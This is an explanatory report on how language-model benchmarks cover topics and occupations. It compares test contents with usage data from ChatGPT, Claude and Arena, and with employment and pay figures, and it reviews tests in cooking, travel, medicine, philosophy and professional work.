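The test includes items from all five domains, so its makers could truthfully report 100% coverage. But 96% of the items are about programming, so a model could score 96% while failing every item in the other four domains. Counted by subcategory, the same items cover only 10 of 25, or 40%.

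Coverage therefore depends heavily on how finely the scheme divides topics. It also tends to rise with the size of a test, because a bigger test is more likely to include an item from a rare topic. Labeling errors inflate coverage too. If the ten law items were really programming questions about legal software, mislabeling just one of them as law would make law count as covered.

Coverage is still worth reporting, because reweighting cannot make up for a domain that has no items. But when every domain has at least some items, each domain's share of the items is much more informative.

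### When the contents don't match the name

A benchmark's title and description can be an unreliable guide to its topics, though reading them is simpler than labeling each item. BenchHub compared the label of each English item with the subjects its benchmark advertises and found that 65.1% of the items fell outside those subjects.

One of the developers decided what each benchmark "advertises" by reading its paper's abstract and its description on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and listing every subject that these supported. If they were too vague, the developer checked the paper's main text and some of the items. Benchmarks with no identifiable subject got no label. A second developer did the same, and the two agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks at the level of the six broad groups.

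NQ-open, a set of general questions, includes a stray item about a Chinese spice powder. ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, has stray items that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Someone looking for questions on food or sports would probably not search either one.

The 65.1% is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts items, so a few very large test sets dominate it. ToolBench and BBQ, a test of social bias, together have more than half of the items in BenchHub's English datasets, and interpreting either one's description more broadly could lower the figure a lot. ToolBench tests the use of tools, which has no obvious subject, so its items about basketball don't make its description misleading. Classifier errors matter less. Corrupting 30% of the labels raised the figure only to about 69%, which suggests that the existing errors inflated it by a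 few points at most. The safest conclusion is that a benchmark's name and summary are a poor guide to its mix of topics, even when they describe its purpose accurately.

### What benchmark makers have to report

Good documentation would make much of the work of identifying a test set's topics unnecessary. Researchers have proposed several standard forms, many inspired by *Datasheets for Datasets*, an earlier scheme for documenting machine learning data. Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) point out in *BenchmarkCards* that a description of the data leaves out a benchmark's scoring method. Their card has fields for both the data and the scoring method.

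The card has a "Domains" field, defined as "Field-specific applications and contexts where it's relevant", and a separate field for the number of items. The sample card for BBQ lists its domains as social bias, fairness and question answering, though question answering is a format, not a subject. It gives the test's size as 58,492 examples but doesn't break that total down by domain. Because the "Domains" field doesn't require each domain's share of the items, a benchmark's maker could properly enter "law, medicine, cooking" whether the test had one cooking question or ten thousand.

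*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire with a section on scope, meaning what an evaluation evaluates, and a breakdown by topic would fit there. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a reader would need. It traces each published score from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. For instance, a reported 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Scores for each subset let readers see which subjects a model is good at, but readers also need the number of items in each subset to work out how much each subject contributed to the total.

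Reuel and colleagues applied their system to 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Software collected much of this information from papers and online repositories, and it may have missed some details that exist. Even so, the figure is very low, and adding a field for topic shares would not achieve much if people leave most of the form blank.

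### How items get into benchmarks

Topic shares are more useful when readers also know how the items were chosen. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what a test claims to measure. A test that claims to measure medical knowledge but contains only anatomy questions has poor construct validity, however carefully its makers wrote them.

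Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. That evidence could be as simple as an explanation that the tasks came from real work, so the share that justified their mix of topics can only be smaller. The methods of selecting items were also mixed:

| How the makers selected items | Used at least in part | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks, then pick items to fit it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
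| Criterion: take items from a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: define the range of tasks, then draw items by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, or using whatever data was easy to get. These benchmarks reflect the choices of whoever produced the data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them is weak evidence of how models handle larger numbers. Convenience sampling can skew topics in the same way. A test assembled from licensing exams will have many questions on licensed professions and few on subjects such as cooking.

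Random sampling reproduces the mix of topics in its source, so a random sample of academic papers contains the topics that academics write about. To match a different mix, benchmark makers need to decide how many items each topic should have and then sample within topics, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and their checklist for benchmark makers includes stating what the test leaves out and measuring the parts of a broad ability separately.

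The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, which is only moderate. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference, and these may be better or worse documented.

### Describing work by activity

Even a complete list of subjects and their shares may not describe a test of professional work well. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that labels such as "finance" or "law" are too coarse, because each includes many different activities with different standards of success. A benchmark can be named after a whole profession but test only a small part of it. The same task can also belong to different kinds of work. For example, compiling a table from a set of reports might be the last step of an analysis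 or a check during an audit.

One proposal classifies benchmark tasks using a list of 18 work activities that occur across occupations, including analysis, design, record-keeping, teaching, troubleshooting and advising. The list was built from 18,796 task descriptions in O*NET, which were narrowed to suitable tasks from occupations that require at least moderate preparation. Of these, 8,372 were clustered into 108 groups, which were combined into the 18 activities after human review. Each benchmark task would be documented with one or two of these activities, the conditions under which the model works, what it has to produce, and which parts of that product the score checks.

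The last item on that list can matter more than the label. One software task, which Hua and colleagues label partly as record-keeping, requires a model to write a script that uploads a file of user records. They wrote a script that uploaded five made-up users, and it passed all six of the task's tests, which check the uploaded file's location and format but don't compare its contents with the original. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a model could change the source data and still pass. So although the label is accurate, a good score is not evidence that the model keeps accurate records.

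The activities are not easy to assign, either. Reviewers found the distinction between record-keeping and carrying out a set procedure rather weak. When a second team member filled in the four fields for three sample tasks, only 7 of the 12 entries fully matched the originals. After the team clarified its definitions, a third member matched 10. Three tasks are a small sample, but the disagreements included the activity labels, so labeling error still needs to be measured even with a short list of general categories. The proposal also provides nowhere to record the number of tasks per activity, and it leaves out unpaid activities and jobs that need little preparation.

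### What a useful topic statement would contain

None of these forms, as it stands, would let a reader calculate topic skew. That takes surprisingly little information. For an invented test of 1,000 items, meant to represent the requests that people send to a household assistant, most of it fits in one table:

| Domain | Items | Weight in the score | Target share | Labels that a person confirmed |
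|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 400 | 40% | 30% | 47 of 50 |
| Health | 300 | 30% | 25% | 44 of 50 |
| Travel | 200 | 20% | 25% | 45 of 50 |
| Repairs | 100 | 10% | 20% | 38 of 50 |

A reader can see that the test has too many cooking items and too few repair items for its purpose, and that the repair labels are the least reliable. Checking the assigned labels reveals only topics that were wrongly assigned, so the makers should also check a random sample of all items for topics the labeler missed.

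A few sentences alongside the table should define each domain, explain where the target shares come from, and state how the test's makers found and selected the items. They should also give the rule for items with several topics and the number of items that fit no domain. For professional tasks, they should explain what the score measures. The makers should also publish each item's label and the model's result on it, unless the questions have to stay secret. Anyone who disagrees with the categories or the target shares could then regroup the items and recompute the score without running the model again.

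## Everyday topics: what people ask and what tests contain

A test of everyday help needs a target share for each topic, and the obvious source is a record of what people ask chatbots. Several such records have appeared since 2025, but their shares differ because they count different things.

### What people ask ChatGPT

The most cited record comes from OpenAI staff and academic economists. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model read a sample of messages and assign each one to a single topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the sample at 1.58 million messages, which adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Three groups of topics made up nearly 80% of use:

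| Topic group | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing, translation, personal messages |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts, products, recipes |

Programming accounted for only 4.2%. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care came to 5.7%, and cooking to 0.9%. A 1,000-item test with the same mix would have 57 items on health and self-care, 42 on programming and nine on cooking. That is more cooking than MMLU has, but giving cooking and programming equal shares would overrepresent cooking.

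The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but other messages grew eightfold.

OpenAI now updates these figures, most recently in October 2026, with a sample of a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all the files. In September 2026 practical guidance led with 28.1% of requests and writing was down to 21.4%. Seeking information had about the same share as writing, roughly one message in five, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together had fallen from 13.5% in July 2024 to 4.6%. (The 4.2% above is for programming alone, so it would be a mistake to read the two numbers as a small rise.)

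The new figures don't continue the old series because OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and restated earlier months, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. In the restated series, requests unrelated to work rise from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing that 67.8% with the "more than 70%" of mid-2025 would wrongly suggest that personal use had declined, when it rose within each series.

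Some of the change in topics also comes from people moving to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. In an update on the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. A programmer who used to paste code into ChatGPT and now works in Codex no longer appears in the data but needs just as much help. New features, by contrast, add requests to the data. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, image and other media requests reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and 8.8% by September. A text-only test doesn't cover these requests, whatever its mix of topics.

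### Why other records give other shares

Claude's users bring it more technical work. In a 2026 report from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work. The sample covered the ordinary chat window and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, but not Claude Code, where much of the programming happens. When Claude usage is sorted by occupation, roughly 30% falls under computer and mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of US workers.

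Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 67.8%, because Anthropic puts coursework in its own category, while OpenAI's figure covers everything that isn't work, including homework. Anthropic also counts conversations, while OpenAI counts messages, so a long exchange about an essay counts once in Anthropic's data and perhaps twenty times in OpenAI's. Claude is probably used more for work than ChatGPT is, though the difference is smaller than the published figures suggest.

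The time when prompts are sampled also affects their mix of topics. Recipe requests to Claude are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test maker who drew prompts only from that week would collect a lot of tax questions.

Two American panels, whose members agreed to share their ChatGPT histories, give more detail on everyday topics. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026) used data from January to October 2026. Everyday life, which includes recipes, trips, home repairs, pets and paperwork, accounted for 12.2%, health and wellness for 10.3%, and technology, which includes both coding and trouble with phones, for 4.4%.

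Fishkin's shares are averages over users, so each person counts equally. He also set aside 131 heavy users who had sent 21% of the prompts. Counting users instead of prompts can greatly change the target mix of topics. If one person sends 90 programming prompts and nine people send ten cooking prompts each, programming is half of the prompts but only a tenth of the average user's mix. A company paying for computing time may care about prompts, but someone who wants to know whether a model suits most people should probably count people.

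The larger panel, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, covers 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health and medicine was the biggest of its 28 subjects and the main topic of 10.2% of conversations. When the researchers used a classifier to look for health in every conversation and included emotional support, the figure was 22%. Both numbers are defensible, but a test maker could use the higher one to justify more than twice as many health questions.

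The programming shares show how far apart the possible targets are:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to July 2025 | ChatGPT messages on programming | 4.2% |
| Fishkin | January to October 2026 | Coding and tech support, averaged over US ChatGPT users | 4.4% |
| Rijo, from OpenAI's files | September 2026 | ChatGPT messages on programming, mathematics and data analysis | 4.6% |
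| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Claude chat and Cowork conversations that produce code or technical work | About 17% |
| Jung and colleagues | April to July 2025 | Arena prompts on programming and AI | About 30% |

The first three nearly agree partly by luck, since they cover different things. A test with a third of its items about code would be badly skewed for the general public using ChatGPT but close to right for visitors to Arena. Test designers can use "what users ask" as a target only after specifying the service, the period and the unit.

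### What Arena's visitors ask

Arena is the best-known test whose prompts come from the public. Jung and colleagues grouped its 2025 prompts into eight broad categories. One is everyday life, which includes small shares for food and cooking, travel, health, shopping and home maintenance. Three others cover software, data and AI, and computing infrastructure. Jung and colleagues attribute this emphasis on computing to an overrepresentation of groups such as software developers and people who work with AI.

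Some of the rest comes from people playing with the site. The thousand or so messages that contain only a greeting make up at least 0.7% of the votes, nearly as large a share as cooking has on ChatGPT. The 205 copies of the strawberry question make up 0.15%.

Votes are also unreliable on practical questions, because voters often can't tell which response is right. Jung and colleagues took mathematical prompts with a definite answer and had two language models check the responses. When only one response was correct and the visitor picked a winner, they chose the correct one only 74% of the time. Their mistakes included everyday questions about discounts and taxes. Votes on recipes are even less reliable, because visitors judge a recipe by reading it and vote before anyone could have cooked and tasted the dish.

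### Six common uses and the tests for them

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, approached the mismatch from the side of activities. They started with a survey of Danish workers and looked at the tasks on which a chatbot could save the most time. They sorted these into six uses, then checked the list against the 100 most common work tasks in some four million Claude prompts. One task can involve several uses, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

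| Use | Share of usage in the top 100 tasks | Tests that Miller and Tang found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several, in labs' own reports |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Two, outside labs' reports |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | Several, in labs' own reports |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | Two, in labs' own reports |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None in wide use |

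Structuring data, such as converting references from one citation style to another, is too rare in these figures for its absence from the tests to distort much. The gap in reviewing matters more, although it is narrower than the table suggests. Miller and Tang count repairing faulty software as both technical assistance and reviewing, and one of the tests on their list, SWE-bench Verified, has models fix real bugs. Reviewing prose lacks a test, even though editing or critiquing text that the user supplied made up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample.

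Tests also cover summarizing less than they appear to. Miller and Tang prefer the MRCR test, in which a model has to find one planted passage among similar ones in a very long text. A model could do this well and still write a poor summary.

The study's usage data describe paid work, so they barely cover dinner or holidays. The six uses are also activities rather than topics, so a request for a summary could concern a court ruling or a bread recipe. The study's list of benchmarks is more informative about topics. It contains 19 different tests as of mid-2025, taken from the release notes and technical reports of seven AI developers. Ten of them are about programming or mathematics. None is devoted to cooking, travel, medicine or philosophy, though MMLU and other broad exams include medicine and philosophy. Tests of all four topics exist outside the list.

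### Cooking

Researchers have built several tests about food, but most don't resemble what people ask. FoodieQA (2024) tests cultural knowledge and image recognition with questions about photographs of regional Chinese dishes. CaT-Bench, which Yash Kumar Lal and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to practical cooking. It tests whether a model can tell if one step in a recipe has to come before another. Onions must be chopped before they are fried, for example, but the oven can be turned on before or after the chopping. The best model then available had an F1 score of 0.59 when it only gave an answer, and 0.73 when it also had to explain the answer. Current models would very likely do better.

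Someone cooking at 6 p.m. with half a cabbage and a child who can't eat nuts needs a dish that works with what is in the kitchen, in the time available. No widely used benchmark tests whether a model can suggest one. A program or a careful grader could easily check whether a recipe contains nuts, whether the chicken reaches a safe temperature and whether the quantities fit the number of people. Checking whether the dish tastes good would require cooks. The nearest thing to a public measure at present is Arena's votes on food prompts.

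### Travel

TravelPlanner, by Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a well-known test of travel planning with 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. The model has to produce a full itinerary, using tools that look up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in a fixed database. A program then checks whether the plan meets the constraints in the request, such as a budget or a hotel that allows pets. It also checks common-sense constraints, such as not sending the traveler to the same restaurant twice or to a museum in a city they have already left.

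A plan passes only if it meets every constraint. GPT-4 produced a passing plan for 0.6% of the requests. This all-or-nothing scoring is severe. A model that satisfied each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The score also depended heavily on the setup. Later in 2024, Yilun Hao and colleagues had a language model translate each request into formal constraints, then used a solver, a program built for such problems, to find a plan. More than 90% of the plans then passed. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

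Anthropic found that itineraries are among the most common plans people make with Claude for personal purposes. But TravelPlanner leaves out travel advice, such as whether November is a sensible month to visit Vietnam with a toddler, or which of two neighborhoods is quieter. Some answers to these questions are better than others, but no database contains them. Real advice also commonly goes wrong because it is out of date, such as when it recommends a ferry that stopped running last year, and a fixed database removes this problem from the test.

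### Medicine

Medicine has far more tests than cooking or travel, and it is the clearest example of how much the form of a question matters. The older tests are exams, usually MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA in late 2022 and its successor scored 86.5% a few months later, so the exam has long been too easy to separate good models. Exam questions can also contain errors. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of 57% for MMLU's virology section.

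An exam question contains the relevant facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers, whereas a worried person mentions whatever seems important to them. In the Rutgers panel, people asked a question in four in five health conversations and hardly ever asked ChatGPT to write something, so a test of everyday medicine ought to contain conversations.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, does contain them. It has 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health workers, and the model has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, and gave each criterion a number of points, negative for harmful or misleading content. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score for one reply is

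points earned / highest possible points

If a conversation has three positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, a reply that meets the first two but makes an error worth −4 scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. The score is therefore not a percentage of correct answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at release, and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. On the thousand hardest conversations, GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025, compared with 32% for o3. OpenAI designed the test and reports its own models' scores on it, which is a reason for some caution, although the conversations and criteria are public.

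Even good replies may not help people much. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever it liked, such as a search engine. People left out details or missed the right suggestion when the model made it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the 60-point gap between a model alone and a person using a model is larger than most gaps between models, and neither exams nor prepared conversations can measure it.

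### Philosophy

Exams have plenty of philosophy, but there is little sign that users ask about it much, which is the reverse of the pattern for cooking. OpenAI's topic list for ChatGPT has no philosophy category. MMLU has 311 questions in its philosophy subject, 346 on moral disputes and 895 on moral scenarios, together 11% of the exam.

Most of the questions under "philosophy" and "moral disputes" cover textbook material, such as Kant's view of lying or which objection a certain author raised, and the correct option is the one that matches the textbook. The moral scenarios call for a judgment by ordinary American standards. A model can do well on all of these questions, as the best models now do, without being able to develop an argument or notice that an objection doesn't address the claim it is meant to refute.

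Open discussion is much harder to score. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. Experts on Dennett's work saw his answer alongside four from the model and picked his 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This tests how well the model imitates Dennett, and a good imitation may still contain bad philosophy. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice on everyday dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's, but unsound advice can also persuade readers.

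Arena's votes don't settle the matter either. Jung and colleagues looked at votes on political and historical disputes, where a response that sets out several views might deserve to win. In 81 votes where exactly one response took a side, that response won 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A usable test of philosophical discussion would probably need graders who can assess an argument whose conclusion they reject, and no widely used benchmark has such graders.

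## Professional topics: which occupations tests cover

Wang and colleagues checked benchmarks for AI agents against targets based on employment and pay to see how well tests cover paid work. They included a benchmark if the model had to act step by step in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks resembled real work. This gave them 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, which they compared with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET.

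They found the tasks overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mostly programming. By their count, this job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Three other families get very little testing, though most of their work is digital:

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | Share of the work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
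| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

The percentages are out of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the 10,288 tasks that the team labeled, presumably because a task that belongs to two families counts twice. Management has about 270 examples and law has about 60.

These figures describe only tests for agents. Law is common in exams such as MMLU but rare in tests where a model does a lawyer's work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older, single-step tests cover parts of many fields that agent benchmarks neglect.

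The digital shares come from a language model that labeled each O*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option for work that consists mainly of dealing with people, such as persuading a colleague not to resign. The 88% digital share for management is therefore probably closer to the share of the work that isn't manual than to the share an agent could do on a computer.

The 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain scheme. This figure appears to count job families, since 13 of 23 is 56.5%. If so, the other ten families have no tasks. Large benchmarks are often narrow. WebShop's 12,251 tasks cover two families and SWE-bench's 2,294 programming tasks cover three, while 220 tasks from GDPval, a test of office work described below, cover 11. Outside computing, business and office work, the tasks also tend to be simple, requiring six steps or fewer.

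### How employment and pay enter the comparison

As formulas, the employment and pay targets for a job family are sums over its occupations:

employment = Σ workers

pay = Σ workers × median salary

Suppose an occupational family consists of 100,000 managers with a median salary of $120,000 and 300,000 clerks with a median of $40,000. Multiplying headcount by median salary gives $12 billion for each group, so clerks make up 75% of employment but half of estimated pay. Using the median instead of the mean understates pay in occupations where a few people earn far more than the rest.

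The 7.6% employment share for computing may be too high, since Anthropic puts the same job family at 4% of US workers. O*NET splits some of the occupations in the employment statistics into several finer ones. If Wang and colleagues gave each finer occupation the full headcount, they counted some workers more than once. A lower share would mean that benchmarks are even more concentrated on computing relative to its share of employment.

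Skills need another step, because nobody counts how many people negotiate for a living. O*NET rates the importance of 41 work activities, such as getting information or coaching others, for each occupation. Wang and colleagues multiplied each occupation's workers by this rating and added up the results:

effective employment = Σ workers × importance of the activity

If negotiating is rated 4 for the managers and 1 for the clerks, the total is 700,000, which is more than the number of people in the example. Wang and colleagues point out that only the relative sizes of these totals are meaningful.

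The benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%), but most of the effort goes into two: getting information and working with computers. Activities that involve other people are largely missing, though they are part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues stress that the two favored activities make up less than 5% of employment, though their own figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. If all 41 activities had equal shares, any two would make up 4.9%, so these two are at least as common in the labor market as the average activity. The problem is that agent tests contain so little of the other 39.

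### A bank's map of 452 benchmarks

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, maps public benchmarks of all kinds to the same 41 activities. Hudson found tests for only 24 of them. A benchmark can count toward several activities, and the numbers are extremely uneven:

| Work activity | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Processing information | 328 |
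| Making decisions and solving problems | 303 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 21 |
| Establishing and maintaining relationships | 6 |
| Performing administrative activities | 4 |
| Developing objectives and strategies | 2 |
| Controlling machines and processes | 1 |
| Coaching, staffing, negotiating and 14 others | 0 |

Even 24 is a generous count, because nine of the 21 benchmarks for assisting and caring are versions of MMLU, and only the two versions of HealthBench contain conversations with patients. One of the two benchmarks for developing strategies is the bar exam. Hudson made the assignments by hand and calls them a candidate mapping that still needs validation.

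The count is too strict in other ways. Wang and colleagues found tasks for 35 of the same 41 activities, partly because they labeled individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. They also included tests such as Sotopia, where models play characters in social situations. Hudson's source, a large collection of published scores, lacks these tests, so "no public benchmark" here means none in that collection.

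For a bank, the gaps matter most in regulated work. Hudson found few widely used tests of compliance reasoning or financial crime investigation, so the scores for those areas come from substitute tests. The activity "evaluating information to determine compliance with standards" has 46 benchmarks, but a model could do well on some of these without knowing anything about money laundering rules. For example, TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and ScreenSpot tests whether a model can locate buttons on a screen.

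### Tests made from professionals' own work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to cover more occupations. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector, it selected up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

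People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a person, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the occupation grade a model by comparing its product with the human one, without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. One comparison takes more than an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time.

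Wages determined which occupations the test includes, but not how much each one counts. Each of the 44 occupations has 30 tasks, five of them in the public set of 220, so a plain average weights the occupations equally. That average doesn't measure performance across the economy, despite the test's name. Five tasks are too few to score an occupation reliably. If a model has a 50% chance of winning on each task, the standard error for one occupation is about 22 percentage points.

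Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out manual work, proprietary software, and tasks that depend on talking to people or on knowledge nobody has written down. They also gave the model all the context it needed, whereas office workers often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

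Other teams have since extended this approach, each with its own target:

- *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the combined total to 80. That is barely two tasks per new occupation, and the paper warns that the added tasks are not a sample weighted by economic output.
- *JobBench* (2026) concentrates on work that experts most want to hand over to an AI. A well-paid task that people enjoy doing themselves could rank high in GDPval's scheme and low in this one.
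- Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, asked experts for projects they had already completed. They collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of mostly digital work, though 323 were still awaiting a final check. When they sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into the same fields, 13 of the 55 had no tests at all.

Management has a new test too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) wrote 615 questions based on 238 business school cases in 18 disciplines. In one, the model must advise on whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who clashes with its collaborative culture. They turned the instructors' solutions into checklists, which another language model used to grade the answers. The best two of the three models tested met 87% and 88% of the criteria on average, but they met every criterion on fewer than half of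 the questions.

Little testing in a field therefore doesn't imply that models are bad at it. But a business case provides the relevant facts, so the questions don't test a manager's ability to get them out of people who may be busy, mistaken or protecting their own jobs.

### ORQA: questions from regulators and professional bodies

Expert-written tasks are expensive, which limits how many occupations they can cover. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, used documents that already set the rules for each occupation. They built their questions in five steps:

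1. Choose occupations, starting with those that have the highest total pay in each major group.
2. List trusted publishers for each occupation, such as regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. For nurses, the list includes nursing associations and state boards. The search ignores every other website.
3. Have a language model pick out a passage of one to three sentences that states a rule or procedure.
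4. Turn the passage into a multiple-choice question with six options, the last two always being "all of the above" and "none of the above".
5. Run automatic checks, such as whether the passage supports exactly one answer. Questions that three smaller models all answer correctly are too easy and drop out.

One question for veterinarians is about the highest safe concentration of anesthetic gas during surgery on a large animal. The answer comes from a US workplace safety agency, whose website supplied nearly a tenth of all the questions. Two people checked an early batch by hand, and their judgments of which questions were good matched the automatic ones about 67% of the time, so some weak questions probably remain.

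The final set has 480 questions on 116 occupations. These occupations fall into 21 of the 23 major groups in the federal scheme, though Krishnan and colleagues describe the 21 as all of them. The two missing groups are the military and healthcare support, which includes home health aides, one of the largest occupations in the country.

Fifteen models answered the questions from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.4%, GPT-5.4 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.7%, while smaller and older models got 33% to 41%. Guessing would give about 17%. Newer models would probably do better. The leading models' scores varied enormously by occupation:

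| Group or occupation | Questions | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 52 | 78–80% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 13 | 44–46% |
| Office and administrative support | 23 | 36–43% |
| Financial managers | 3 | 89–100% |
| Fish and game wardens | 3 | 0–11% |
| Sheet metal workers | 3 | 0% |
| Actuaries | 4 | 0% |

A model's score for a single occupation is almost no evidence of its ability in that occupation, because there are only about four questions per occupation on average. Krishnan and colleagues ran each question three times, but that doesn't add new questions. If GPT-5.4 had the same 60% chance of answering every question correctly, it would still miss all the questions in about 6% of occupations with three questions and 2.5% of those with four. Two to six scores of zero would therefore be normal among a hundred such occupations, and Krishnan and colleagues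 name three. All the leading models failed the three questions for sheet metal workers, so those questions are hard, but three other questions about the same occupation might not be.

The scores for healthcare and office support differ by nearly 40 points, with standard errors of about 6 and 10 points, so the gap is too large to be chance. But the office questions may be more obscure, as some questions in the set certainly are. One for flight attendants is about boarding pay at a particular airline when passengers leave a delayed flight and board again. The answer is in the airline's union contract, where a flight attendant would look it up. The leading models' overall scores rose to between 78% and 80% when they could search the web.

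ORQA also includes many physical occupations that agent benchmarks leave out. The 15 models averaged 47.6% accuracy for hands-on jobs and 48.1% for desk jobs. They seem to answer questions about the written rules of physical trades about as accurately as questions about those of office work, but knowing the rules is only a small part of being able to do a physical task such as running a punch press.

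### Can programming tests stand in for other work?

Wang and colleagues mention the obvious defense of having so many programming tests, which is that people use software in nearly every field, so a model that writes good software can speed up other kinds of work. An agent that can program can also reconcile accounts or search thousands of contracts. One could also argue that programming is a good test of general ability because it requires planning, attention to detail and checking one's work. If so, an employer could use a coding score to help predict how well a model would do tasks that involve no code.

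Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) compares a model before and after extra training on office tasks, using 731 programming tasks. After the training, the model ran formal tests of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also spent less effort rereading, and its changes to the code were about a quarter as long. Checking more and repeating less would help in most jobs. But the experiment shows transfer from office work to programming, and the defense of coding tests depends on transfer in the other direction.

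*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench with their scores on the paper's own test of 14,855 business questions. Models that scored higher on SWE-bench also did better on questions about finance, economics, statistics and operations. They did better on applied tasks in analysis, trading and consulting too, but above about 60% on SWE-bench, further gains in coding brought little improvement on those tasks.

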